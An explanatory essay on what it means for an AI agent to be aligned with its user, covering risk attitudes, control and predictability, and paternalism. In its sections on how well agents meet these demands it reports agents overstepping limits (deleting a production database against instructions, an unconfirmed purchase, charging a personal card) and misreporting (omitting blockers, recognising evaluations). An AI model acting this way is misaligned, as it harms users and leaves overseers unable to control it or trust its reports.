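# What it means for an AI agent to be aligned with its user's interests

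## What is an AI agent, and what does it mean for it to act for someone?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that can carry out complex actions with little supervision and has permission to do so. It may book a flight, answer email, place an order or move savings between accounts for a person who has handed over part of the work of getting something they want. Researchers in computer science, economics and philosophy ask when such an agent is *aligned* with that person, which roughly means that its actions fit the person's interests. Alignment is harder to achieve when the person's instructions leave something out or the outcome depends on chance, and both are true of most errands.

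The two-part definition, ability plus permission, comes from *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a set of three linked papers for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. An agent needs both, so a language model that could write a flawless bank transfer but has no access to the bank is not yet an agent with respect to that account. It becomes one when its user gives it the login, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

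### Chatbots and agents

Most people first encountered this technology as a chatbot, a program that answers questions in conversation. A chatbot's bad advice has no effect until someone reads it, believes it and acts on it, and that person may notice a problem at any of those steps. As Clatterbuck and colleagues put it, the effects of chatbots are "largely filtered through human agents", while an AI agent's effects reach the world directly. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) gives an everyday example. A chatbot helps draft an email to a coworker, while an agent can read the coworker's message, work out a reply and send it, and the user may learn what it wrote only afterwards.

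*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel et al., 2024) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to book a restaurant table for that evening. The assistant asks about cuisine, place and time, and checks the user's calendar for clashes. It then searches the web, checks a few options with the user, and fills in and submits the form on the restaurant's site. The assistant chooses these steps itself, whereas a calculator or translation program follows steps its makers fixed beforehand. Gabriel and colleagues add that this description makes no claim about whether the machine has beliefs or desires. The assistant has what they call bounded autonomy, which means that it chooses how to pursue the goals its user sets but should not pursue goals of its own.

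For Gabriel and colleagues, that limit is much of what acting for someone means. The rest is the user's expectations, which bind the assistant along with the literal instruction. The assistant should avoid surprising the user and should check in before doing something the user wouldn't expect. Gabriel and colleagues define an assistant by what it is supposed to do rather than what it manages to do, and they have good reason. If every assistant had to be capable of acting in line with expectations, a system that sent an email its user would never have expected would, oddly, no longer count as an assistant. On their definition it is an assistant that malfunctions, so an agent can act for a person and do it badly.

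The best-known consumer agent of late 2026 is probably Muse, which Meta launched for adults in the United States on 8 September. Users message it in its own app or in WhatsApp, according to ABC News, and it can send email, book travel, fill in forms in a browser, negotiate for them, or take on long tasks such as a year's exercise plan. Meta promises in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that each person decides how much access it gets. Schenck (2026) reported in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* that Muse draws up its own plan and goes ahead once the user authorises it. A second agent, called Sentinel, helps to catch actions that the user has not approved.

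The contrast with chatbots is therefore less sharp. A person still makes a decision, but they give permission near the start rather than deciding at every step. They can filter less of what the agent does this way, because someone who approves a plan to find and buy a ticket has not seen the ticket the agent will choose.

Few people have let an AI agent buy things for them. Landymore (2026) notes in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026. Stripe had processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same shopping days a year earlier, so the agents' share was roughly 0.05%. Stripe's head of economic research replied that the technology was three months old. People seem reluctant mainly to hand over the transaction itself. Wahba (2026) reports in *Black Friday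 will put AI shopping agents to the test* that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions for them.

### Users, developers, operators and principals

The *user* is the person for whom the agent acts. The *developer* is the company that builds and trains the model behind the agent. An *operator* is a business that builds a product on a developer's model and offers it to users. For example, an airline is an operator if its booking assistant runs on a model it rents. Meta is both the developer and the operator of Muse.

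A *principal* is any party whose instructions an agent acts on or on whose behalf it acts, and one agent may have several. The constitution that Anthropic wrote to guide the conduct of its Claude models lists three: Anthropic itself, the operators who build on its programming interface, and the end users. The Decoder, a news site, describes these as parties whose instructions Claude should weigh, which suggests that those instructions may conflict.

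Society gives the agent no instructions but has to live with the results, so Gabriel and colleagues describe alignment as a relation among four parties: the AI system, its user, its developer and society. An agent can go wrong by unduly favouring one of them over another. For example, a shopping agent might benefit the developer at the user's expense by steering the user towards the developer's business partners, or reserve forty seats to be sure of getting its user two, leaving fewer for everybody else in the queue. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) studies what developers owe to users and considers only the user, AI and developer. It credits Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling with observing that standard accounts of the alignment problem have tended to leave out systems that advance the developer's interests against the user's.

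*User alignment* is the fit between what an agent does and its user's interests. An agent can be aligned with its user and still endanger other people.

### Two diners and one set of odds

It is tempting to think that an agent needs only two kinds of information to serve its user well: how much the user values each possible result, and how likely each result is. Decision theory has a standard way to combine them. A *probability* is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely something is, so that an even chance is 0.5. A *utility* is a number for how much an outcome is worth to a particular person, which may have little to do with its price. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of the utilities it may bring, weighted by their probabilities. If $S_1, \dots, S_n$ are the ways the world may turn out, then for an action $A$

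$$EU(A) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(S_i)\,u(A \mid S_i),$$

where $p(S_i)$ is the probability of a given state of the world and $u(A \mid S_i)$ is the utility of doing $A$ in that state.

Clatterbuck and colleagues try the idea out on two diners, Nate and Kate. Restaurant A is a fashionable new place that takes no reservations. Restaurant B is mediocre and certain to have a table. Both diners value A more than twice as much as B, and both put the chance of getting into A at about one half. To have numbers to work with, let dinner at A be worth 10 to each of them, dinner at B 4, and a wasted trip 0. Then

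$$EU(A) = 0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 5, \qquad EU(B) = 1 \times 4 = 4.$$

An agent that maximises expected utility tries A for both Nate and Kate. With these values, it would try A whenever the chance $p$ of getting a table was above 40%, because $10p$ is then greater than 4. That suits Nate, but Kate prefers to avoid the risk and picks B.

Kate knows the odds and agrees with Nate about the food, but she gives more weight than he does to the bad outcome. This weighting is her *risk attitude*, and Kate is risk-averse. An agent that knew only the odds and how much the diners valued each outcome would have to treat them alike, and it would be wrong about one of them.

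If Kate values certainty, a sure table at B may be worth more than 4 to her, in which case the original numbers were too low. Formal theories of risk can include her preference for certainty in those numbers or account for it separately. Either way, the agent needs to know how much she values certainty, and it can't work that out from her opinion of the two restaurants and the odds of a table.

### The cheapest flight

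Kate's agent knows what she thinks of the restaurants, but often an agent has only a one-sentence instruction to go on. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) imagine a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent buys the cheapest ticket, which is nonrefundable and has an extremely long layover. The traveller would have wanted to avoid the layover but never thought to rule it out.

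The agent followed the instruction, because there was no cheaper flight, but it failed to serve the traveller's interests, and the mistake is expensive to undo. The trip's value to the traveller depends on time and sleep as well as money, but the traveller mentioned only money. If a chatbot had made the same mistake, it would have taken a few seconds to correct, because the traveller would have seen the layover in the itinerary and asked for something else.

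The economists Ellis and Huang treat the case as a *principal-agent problem*. Such problems typically arise when somebody who acts for another has interests of their own, like an estate agent who would rather sell a house quickly than hold out for the best price. The flight agent has no stake in layovers. Ellis and Huang instead trace the problem to people's inability to fully state their preferences, which is likely to persist. The traveller could have written a longer request that excluded layovers of more than four hours, but would probably still not have mentioned departures at five in the morning or the airline they had sworn never to use again.

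### Where the question came from

In an influential definition, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI system A aligned with a person H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do" (*Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, 2018). Christiano calls H the "operator"; here, H is the user. The definition concerns A's motive and leaves out its knowledge and skill. Suppose A thinks that H likes apples and goes to the store to buy some, when H really prefers oranges. Christiano counts A as aligned because it was trying to do what H wants, even though it was wrong about what that was. By the same reasoning, the flight agent would be aligned but badly informed if it bought the long-layover ticket because it thought price was the traveller's only concern.

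Christiano grants that a broader definition, which would count the apples example as a failure of alignment, is also defensible. He prefers the narrow one because the broad one includes many problems that he considers much less urgent and that likely need totally different techniques. This division of research makes sense if the main fear is a powerful system that works against people, but it is less useful to someone holding a nonrefundable ticket. User alignment follows the broader definition because it means a fit between the agent's conduct and the user's interests.

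The narrow definition also depends on two expressions that Christiano himself finds unclear, "trying" and "what H wants", the second of which he calls "even more problematic". "Trying" is unclear because we can't simply infer an AI system's motives from the objective that its training rewarded, just as we can't conclude that people try to maximise their reproductive success because evolution selected for it. Together, the two expressions leave a gap in the definition, because an agent that is mistaken about what its user wants may look the same from outside as one that pursues something else.

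In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, considers what an agent should be aligned with. Gabriel separates a person's instructions from their intentions, preferences, interests and values, and shows that an agent that follows one of these may go against another. Following instructions literally works poorly, as King Midas found when everything he touched turned to gold. Similarly, an agent that researchers trained to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners kept circling to collect points and never finished the race. Gabriel compares these targets mainly for cases with one person and one agent, then turns to groups of people who disagree about morality, where the central challenge is to find fair principles they can endorse despite their differences. The 2024 book on assistants also treats the developer and society as parties,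 and proposes that an assistant is aligned with its user when it meets requirements of benefit, control and predictability, meaning that it benefits the user, on request, in the way the user expects.

Later in 2024 Clatterbuck and colleagues pointed out that recent work on aligning agents, that book included, had not explicitly addressed attitudes to risk. Their own starting point was the thought that if users are cautious, their agents should be cautious too. They found it intuitive and far from obviously correct. Whether it holds depends on four questions:

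1. *What do we demand of an aligned agent?* Good results, control by the user and an absence of surprises are all attractive, and an agent may be unable to deliver all of them at once.
2. *What are attitudes to risk, and why do they matter to people?* Kate's caution may be only her method of getting decent dinners. Or she may value it for itself, in which case a gamble in her name takes something from her even when it pays off.
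3. *What is the relationship between the agent and its user?* The agent may be a representative, whose choices other people read as the user's own, or a tool that the user picks up for the sake of results.
4. *How is the agent built, and how well does it perform?* A developer may fit it to one person or sell the same version to everybody. It may remember past dealings or start afresh each time, and the user may have one agent or a choice of several.

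The answers depend on one another, as Kate's dinners show. If her agent writes to her guests in her name, so that they take its choice of restaurant for hers, and if caution is part of how she likes to live, then it should book B. Suppose instead that she treats the agent as a tool for eating well, and dines out every Friday. Over fifty Fridays, the expected utility is 250 units at restaurant A and 200 at B, so if she is cautious only for the sake of good dinners, an agent that overrode her caution would serve her better. But she would also go home hungry on about twenty-five evenings, and might well stop using the agent before the higher average became clear. Each policy also assumes that somebody can build the agent it needs, either one that gauges Kate's caution correctly or one whose record is good enough to justify ignoring it.

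## What must an agent do for its user to count as well served?

In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling tentatively define an aligned assistant as one that benefits its user on request and in the way the user expects. They reach this definition by considering the faults of two simpler ideas. An assistant that only followed instructions could harm a user who had the facts wrong. An assistant that aimed directly at the user's good would avoid that, but people who came to depend on it could no longer be sure they controlled their own lives. The conditions about requests and expectations are meant to reduce that risk.

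Clatterbuck and colleagues turn the definition into demands for *benefit*, *control* and *predictability*. The demand for control is stronger than the clause it comes from. Someone who tells an agent to sort out their savings and then can't stop it has asked for help but has no control over the agent.

### Rival readings of the demands

Long and Chilton (2026), in *SPEAR*, imagine a user who tells an agent to book a flight to a conference. The company account has expired, so the agent pays with the user's own card, which the booking page has on file, and reports only that the flight is booked. If benefit depends on outcomes alone, the user has done fairly well, since they have a suitable flight and can probably claim the money back. If it also depends on the manner of getting there, the agent has served them badly, because it treated permission to book as permission to decide who pays. (What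 the benefit itself consists in, such as satisfied wishes or a healthier life, is a separate question.)

Control can mean at least four things, which require different things of the user. Control by instruction requires foresight. The traveller who asked for the cheapest flight had this kind of control and still got the terrible layover. Control by approval requires attention at every step and enough knowledge to judge what the agent proposes. With a veto, the agent goes ahead unless the user objects, so the user has to notice a problem in time. Choice among products takes the least effort, because the user picks an agent with a known character and then leaves it alone.

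Another possibility, from Clatterbuck and colleagues, is to fit the agent so closely to the user that it does what the user would have told it to do. It's doubtful that this counts as control, because an agent could match all the user's other choices and still ignore an order to stop.

Results and means can each be predictable, often one without the other. A saver with a fixed-rate deposit knows exactly how much it will pay but doesn't know what the bank does with the money. If the saver instead chooses a fund that tracks the stock market, they know what the fund holds but can't tell what it will be worth in ten years.

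### The retirement-savings case

Clatterbuck and colleagues use retirement savings to show how the demands conflict. Most people are risk-averse, so if they chose every investment themselves, they would plausibly keep picking safe ones, such as government bonds or certificates of deposit. Over a working life, this would almost certainly leave them with far less than a mix that included stocks. Financial advisers therefore tend not to give clients full control over individual investments, and instead offer them packages that experts have put together.

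Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce figures from the brokerage firm Charles Schwab for the hypothetical performance of three such packages from 1970 to 2014.

| | Conservative | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks / bonds / cash | 30% / 50% / 20% | 60% / 30% / 10% | 80% / 15% / 5% |
| Growth of $10,000 | $389,519 | $676,126 | $892,028 |
| Annualised return | 8.1% | 9.4% | 10.0% |
| Annualised volatility | 9.1% | 15.6% | 20.5% |
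| Maximum loss | 14.0% | 32.3% | 44.4% |

Volatility here is the standard deviation of returns, a measure of how widely they scatter around their average. A difference of 1.9 percentage points in annual return looks small, but over the whole period the aggressive portfolio ends with about 2.3 times as much money as the conservative one. (At these rates the sums take about 47 years to build up, and 1970 to 2014 is only 45, so something in the published figures is slightly off. The comparison between portfolios survives.)

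An agent that considered only the final sum would choose the aggressive portfolio for everybody, but each extra point of return comes with a larger increase in maximum loss as the portfolios get riskier. Moving from conservative to moderate adds 1.3 points of return and 18.3 points of maximum loss, while moving from moderate to aggressive adds only 0.6 points of return and another 12.1 points of loss. A portfolio that has lost 44.4% must then grow by about 80% to recover, compared with about 16% after a loss of 14.0%. Someone who retires just after the fall may not have time to wait for that recovery.

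The value of the aggressive portfolio also depends on how much control the user keeps. Suppose an agent puts a cautious saver's $100,000 into it and leaves her a veto. When the balance drops to $55,600, she may well use the veto, sell everything and never recover the loss. She would then have done better with the conservative portfolio, whose worst loss would have left her with $86,000. Without her veto, the agent could keep her invested through the fall and probably earn her more, but she could not stop it if its strategy turned out to be wrong.

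The table shows clearly how return trades off against possible loss, in a form that Clatterbuck and colleagues think even unsophisticated investors can grasp. But it doesn't measure what it costs to let savers decide for themselves. Even the conservative portfolio is 30% stocks, and Schwab's experts offer no all-stock or all-bond portfolio, so the table leaves out savers who would have chosen only deposits.

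Predictability conflicts with benefit here as well. All three portfolios are equally transparent about means, since each is a short list of percentages, but the aggressive portfolio's results vary more than twice as widely as the conservative one's. More control may not make results more predictable. Clatterbuck and colleagues expect that an investor with little knowledge would get less predictable results from picking each holding by hand than from an expert's portfolio.

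### Why the best means are hard to predict

Clatterbuck and colleagues observe that a user who could predict which investments would serve them best would arguably not need an assistant, let alone a sophisticated AI. An expert agent is useful because it knows things its user doesn't, so its most valuable decisions will tend to be ones the user would not have foreseen. Restricting it to foreseeable decisions would waste that knowledge.

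This argument works when people delegate for expertise, but much less well when they delegate errands to save time. Someone who asks an agent to book a table could have predicted every click. In such cases the agent can be predictable with almost no loss of usefulness, so it has no excuse for surprising the user.

Even when an agent knows more than its user, the user can often recognise a good decision that they could not have predicted. A saver who would never have come up with a 60/30/10 split can follow the reasons for it, and can say in advance what loss would be too much. Long and Chilton describe a travel agent that settles such limits with its user before buying a flight. Asked for an "affordable and convenient" flight, it proposes one from LaGuardia, under $400, leaving between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. The user replies that JFK is fine if it saves at least $100. The user still can't predict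 which flight the agent will buy, but knows the limits on its choice. That is probably as much predictability as anyone should want from an agent that knows more than they do.

### Necessary, tradeable or ranked?

Clatterbuck and colleagues think that Gabriel and colleagues treat the three demands as both jointly necessary and jointly achievable, and they doubt that both claims are true. The best way to argue that all three are necessary is to remove them one at a time. The traveller with the long layover had control and a predictable agent, but got little benefit. An agent might also move part of its user's salary into a pension every month, as it had announced and to the user's lasting advantage, but give the user no way to switch it off. That agent would provide benefit and predictability without control. The agent that charged the wrong card got its user a flight they had asked for, but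 in a way they had no reason to expect. In each case, more of the other two qualities would not fix the fault.

When the three demands conflict, an agent can't fully meet them all. If alignment requires all three in full, no retirement agent is aligned, and the definition doesn't help anyone choose between a decent one and a terrible one. A defender can reply that alignment requires only enough of each, which seems right, but how much is enough varies from task to task.

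That variation is the best argument for treating the demands as tradeable. People who hire a financial adviser give up control over single investments in return for better results, and this is generally considered reasonable. One kind of control, reviewing an agent's work before it takes effect, can also make up for a lack of predictability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. A person using a coding assistant, for example, can catch its mistakes during review. The paper concludes that the reliability people require of an agent should rise with its autonomy.

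If an agent can trade any of its user's wishes against the others, a large enough benefit can override any limit the user sets. For example, an agent told never to use its user's personal card may decide that saving $200 matters more.

A ranking of the demands would rule that out, and Rabanser and colleagues do something similar when they score agents. Their overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability but leaves out safety, which they define as how often an agent breaks set rules and how much harm follows. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still get a good average, so they treat safety as a hard constraint. They measure reliability and set aside the alignment of values, but the same reasoning applies to a user's prohibitions, since choosing a hundred flights well does not make up for emptying the wrong account.

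But a strict ranking with control at the top goes too far. The agent would have to ask about everything, because no gain could justify skipping even a trivial request for approval. If an airline cancels a flight at midnight and one seat is left on the next, most travellers would want the agent to take it without waking them. A mixed rule handles these cases better: the agent may not do what the user has forbidden, must get approval for costly, irreversible actions unless the user has authorised them in advance, and may weigh the demands against one another in everything else. The agent could then take the midnight seat without asking only if the traveller had thought to authorise emergency rebookings, so the rule doesn't remove the need for judgement.

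### How well agents meet the demands

Some failures of control have already happened in products on the market. Rabanser and colleagues cite an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's browsing agent Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. These incidents don't show how common such failures are, so Rabanser and colleagues ran repeated tests on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

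They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistance that involves web browsing and handling files, and 26 from τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service. Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail on purpose. To measure whether an agent gets the same result each time, they give every task a consistency score

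$$c = (2s - 1)^2,$$

where $s$ is the share of attempts at that task that succeeded, and then average the scores over all the tasks. A task that the agent solves five times out of five contributes 1, and so does a task that it fails every time, because the measure deliberately ignores ability. Four successes out of five contribute only 0.36, and three contribute 0.04. The formula may look harsh, but if each attempt has an 80% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of five successes in a row is only about 33%.

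Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only a little while accuracy rose much faster. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for all the models, which makes their results hard to predict. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from one attempt to the next but varied the order. Many coped well with broken tools but did worse when a request was reworded, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways to solve a problem.

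Recent agents' stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate than it used to be, so an agent that reports 80% confidence is more likely to be right about 80% of the time. But on the GAIA benchmark, agents got no better at giving higher confidence to the tasks they solved than to those they failed, and some of the newest got worse. Users need agents to make that distinction if they hope to check only the doubtful cases. Otherwise, they have to check nearly everything or accept that some errors will get through.

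Recent models broke fewer rules in the customer-service test. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, and severe violations were rare. These results are encouraging for control, but they come from a small set of tasks judged by another language model, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.5, its newest model in the study. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that an agent may consistently pursue something its user does not want. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability to the qualities that evaluators should test in agents that act on the world or keep memories. Recoverability matters for the veto in particular, because an objection raised after the action helps only if somebody can undo it.

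OpenAI measured unwanted actions more directly in its own tests of newer models. One evaluation counted unintended outcomes such as deleting data or sharing a dashboard too broadly, and GPT-6 Astra produced them 89% less often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Extra confirmation and automated review reduced them further, which is some evidence that approval prevents unwanted actions as well as reassuring users. The 89% figure is relative, so it doesn't show how often these actions still happen.

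In November 2026 OpenAI released two successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, and scored about the same on most other alignment tests. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this problem under the heading "Blocker Deception". OpenAI added instructions to its coding agent, Codex, that substantially reduce these omissions.

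The omissions partly offset the improvement in conduct. A user who receives a finished sales report can't tell whether the agent had all the figures or worked around a gap, and so can't judge the benefit or decide whether to step in. There is also reason to doubt that the models behave as well in real offices as in simulated ones. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that the system card also records more signs of recognising evaluations in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is a commentator's impression, drawn partly from other users' mostly negative reactions, but it concerns benefit to the user, which a test of improper actions would miss.

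### SPEAR and the passage of time

People may also supervise an agent less as it succeeds. Long and Chilton imagine a traveller who, after several good bookings, checks only the agent's summary and lets it buy any flight under $400 without asking. If the summary leaves out obstacles, the traveller is checking only the least reliable part of the agent's work.

Long and Chilton, who work on human-computer interaction at Columbia University, think that developers can't finish the job of alignment before release, because users and agents go on changing how they deal with each other. Their list of demands, published in October 2026, has five headings, the first three of which they take from earlier work by Terry and colleagues:

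- *Specification*: how people express what they want and reach a shared understanding with the agent.
- *Process*: how the agent decides when to act, ask, defer or pause.
- *Evaluation*: how people and agents agree on what counts as success.
- *Adaptation*: what the agent should carry forward from past dealings and what it should leave behind.
- *Recalibration*: how people adjust their trust, expectations and behaviour as they learn what agents can do.

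Specification and process largely overlap with control. Evaluation makes explicit an assumption behind the three demands, that users can tell whether an agent has served them well. Long and Chilton compare two true messages about a flight. The first only confirms the flight. The traveller can act only on the second, which gives the price, points out that the plane lands 30 minutes after their deadline, and offers to look for an earlier flight.

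One problem with adaptation can't be seen in any single errand. Suppose the company account fails again and this time the agent asks first. The user agrees to pay by personal card this once and claim the money back. The agent proposes the same card for the next trip, the user accepts because it's convenient, and after a few trips the workaround is routine. Each booking was beneficial, approved and expected, yet the user now regularly lends money to their employer. Long and Chilton suggest that the agent should raise the matter again when circumstances change, for example by offering to switch back once the company account works.

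An agent can come to match its user's expectations because it improves or because the user adjusts their expectations to fit it. A user who has learned to expect very little will find a poor agent predictable, which is a weakness in the idea that an agent should help in the way its user expects. Long and Chilton therefore want expectations to match what the system can actually do, and don't count more trust or less checking as progress in itself.

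*SPEAR* is a position paper and reports no experiments, so whether agents built this way serve people better is untested. Nothing on its list requires the agent to benefit the user, either. A nervous saver and an agent could agree on the goal, when the agent should ask, and what counts as success, and review the arrangement every year. They could still keep all the money in low-interest deposits until the saver retired with too little to live on.

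## Which of the user's wants or interests should the agent serve?

The nervous saver's agent did what the saver wanted and kept to everything they had agreed, but the saver retired poor. Whether the agent served the saver well depends on whether benefiting someone means doing what they want or what is good for them. On most errands this makes no difference, because what a person asks for is also what they would want on reflection and what is good for them, but sometimes the three differ.

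Suppose Ana, who is self-employed, tells her agent to cancel her health insurance because she needs to save money. The policy costs $480 a month, and with it her daily medicine costs $20 a month. Ana doesn't know that the medicine would cost $350 a month without insurance, because she has never had a reason to find out. Her insurer also sells a more basic policy for $300 a month that covers the medicine on the same terms. Cancelling would therefore save her only $150 a month, while switching would save her $180 and keep her covered.

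### Six targets for one request

Gabriel considers six things that an agent might serve, beginning with *instructions*. An agent that serves Ana's instructions cancels the policy, and she can easily check what it did against what she told it. But her instruction leaves a lot unspecified, including when to cancel. If she has paid until the end of the month, an agent that cancels today obeys her just as well as one that waits, but she loses weeks of cover. Gabriel adds that when people give a machine a broad objective, it will probably be a stand-in for what they care about. Even if the stand-in is almost right, the action that scores best on it may be disastrous. For example, "spend less on health" is a stand-in, and the cheapest way to do it is never to see a doctor.

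An agent that serves Ana's *expressed intentions* tries to work out what she wants her request to achieve. She wants to save money, so it finds the $300 policy and proposes a switch. Gabriel thinks a machine may need a complete model of human language and the culture behind it to grasp what people mean. But intentions can also rest on false beliefs. If Ana intends to go without insurance because she wrongly believes that hospitals treat emergencies free of charge, an agent that understands her perfectly will still help her do it.

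The agent could instead infer what Ana wants from her behaviour, which shows her *revealed preferences*. She has renewed her insurance policy six years running and never missed a prescription, so the agent infers that she values her cover and looks for savings elsewhere. It can use this evidence even when she has no time to direct it, and welfare economists have studied the method thoroughly. But Ana may have renewed the policy because she values it or because she forgot about the direct debit. Gabriel describes the general problem that many different sets of goals would make the same behaviour optimal. Past behaviour is especially weak evidence of what people would choose in an emergency, because most have lived through too few.

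Even if the agent could infer Ana's preferences perfectly from her behaviour, it might not be right to act on them. People choose things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or impatience, and some want to control or hurt others. People also adapt their preferences to what they can get. Someone who grew up without doctors may never have spent money on health care, and an agent that followed their past spending would not buy them any. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for alignment.

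*Informed preferences* are what Ana would want if she were rational and had the facts. An agent that serves them compares the $150 with the $180 and switches her policy. The agent avoids many errors while still taking its goals from her. But nobody can observe what she would want if she were rational and informed, so the agent has to correct her actual preferences using its own theory of how she thinks. Information also doesn't guarantee good ends. Ana might know every price and risk and still want to stop her medicine because she is in despair and thinks she deserves no better. Some philosophers reply that a rational person also has worthwhile ends, and would not devote a life to counting blades of grass. Gabriel finds little agreement among them about which ends qualify.

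An agent that serves Ana's *interests*, meaning what is objectively good for her, keeps her insured even if she insists on cancelling. It won't help her harm herself, and it can rely on fairly wide agreement that health, security, education, autonomy and relationships are part of a good life. Gabriel objects that stealing may be in someone's interest even though they have no right to do it. For example, Ana's agent could get her a better policy by understating her income on a subsidy form. These goods can also conflict, because an agent that overrules Ana to protect her health reduces her autonomy.

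The last target is *values*: the agent does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. If Ana's policy also covers her teenage son, an agent guided by values might let her give up her own cover but refuse to drop his without raising the matter. Gabriel favours this target because it can combine the others, with the user giving directions within fixed moral limits. It is also the vaguest of the six. If Ana's neighbours think it shameful to accept a subsidy and she doesn't, whether her agent should accept one depends on whose values it follows.

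*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) tries to make the idea usable by defining values as criteria that people use to make choices and that are not merely means to something else. A researcher can then ask Ana about choices she made using such a criterion, which is easier than asking what she values in general. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with values and finds that most don't define "values" and rely heavily on preferences instead.

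### Stated, revealed and deep preferences

Clatterbuck and colleagues use a simpler division. *Stated preferences* are what users report, *revealed preferences* are what best explains their behaviour, and *deep preferences* are what would best satisfy their deep values and commitments. Instructions and expressed intentions count as stated preferences. Deep preferences cover most of what informed preferences and the user's own values are meant to capture. Objective interests fit none of these categories, because something can be good for Ana even if she doesn't want it in any of the three senses.

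Stated and revealed preferences diverge especially often when a choice involves risk, and each can correct the other. A user who knows their own bad habits may want the agent to follow what they say, while a user with mistaken beliefs about themselves may do better if it follows what they do. Clatterbuck and colleagues grant that deep preferences might be the ideal target but set them aside because they are the hardest to elicit. Where deep preferences depart from the other two, they recommend that developers impose normative constraints that the agent doesn't learn from the user. This is practical, but it gives up much of the original idea, because the constraints aren't based on the user's particular commitments. A rule against cancelling health insurance without a warning, for example, protects Ana in the same way it protects everybody else.

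Information about a user's commitments would also show an agent how to influence her. In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, Lang (2025) considers the objection that advisers built around people's aspirations could help the powerful manipulate them, and replies that the proposed design should rule out interference by third parties if developers honour it. That condition is demanding, because an insurer, for example, would pay well for access to such an adviser.

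### What makes a life go well

The choice of target depends on an older dispute about *wellbeing*, or what makes a life good for the person who lives it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit sorted the answers into three groups, and an agent would treat Ana differently depending on which it followed.

According to desire theories, Ana's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. This respects her as the judge of her own life, and the usual refinement, which counts only informed desires, accounts for her mistake about hospital bills. But an agent can close the gap between what she wants and what she has either by getting her more or by persuading her to want less.

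Hedonist theories measure how well Ana's life goes by how it feels to her. They explain why getting what one wanted can be disappointing, but they also seem to allow the agent to deceive her. If Ana would sleep better thinking that she had cancelled the policy and saved the money, the agent could leave the policy in place and show her an invented balance. The standard objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, a device that would give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Many people would refuse to plug in, apparently because they want to do things and not just feel as though they had.

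Objective-list theories name goods, such as health, knowledge and friendship, that improve a life whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. They best explain what is wrong with the life of someone who is deprived but content. But it is odd to tell Ana that her life is going well because of things she neither wants nor enjoys, and someone has to decide which goods belong on the list.

An agent doesn't need to settle this dispute to handle most requests. Switching Ana to the cheaper policy gives her what she wants, spares her worry and protects her health. The theories have different implications mainly when she knows the facts and still wants to cancel. In that case, only an objective list clearly gives the agent a reason to think it knows what is good for her better than she does, and that doesn't show that the agent may act on it.

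### When may an agent refuse for the user's own good?

According to the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, an act or omission is *paternalistic* if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, they have not consented, and the only reason for it is to make them better off or promote their good in some other way. An agent that quietly leaves Ana's policy running meets all three conditions.

Several milder responses aren't paternalistic. If the agent tells Ana what her medicine would cost and then does as she decides, it hasn't interfered. If she agreed last year that it should hold any cancellation for three days, she has consented to the delay. A developer that refuses every such request for fear of lawsuits may be a nuisance, but it isn't paternalistic, since its motive is to protect itself. An outright refusal for Ana's own good is harder to classify, because it hardly limits her if she can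 ring the insurer herself but limits her a lot if she is ill in bed and the agent handles all her correspondence.

Paternalism also comes in degrees, and Dworkin distinguishes soft from hard paternalism and weak from strong. *Soft* paternalism permits interference only to make sure a person is acting knowingly and voluntarily. John Stuart Mill's example is a man about to step onto a broken bridge, whom a bystander may hold back if there is no time to warn him. Under *hard* paternalism, the bystander may keep holding him even after he knows the bridge is broken. *Weak* paternalism permits interference with means that would defeat the person's own ends, while *strong* paternalism permits interference with the ends themselves.

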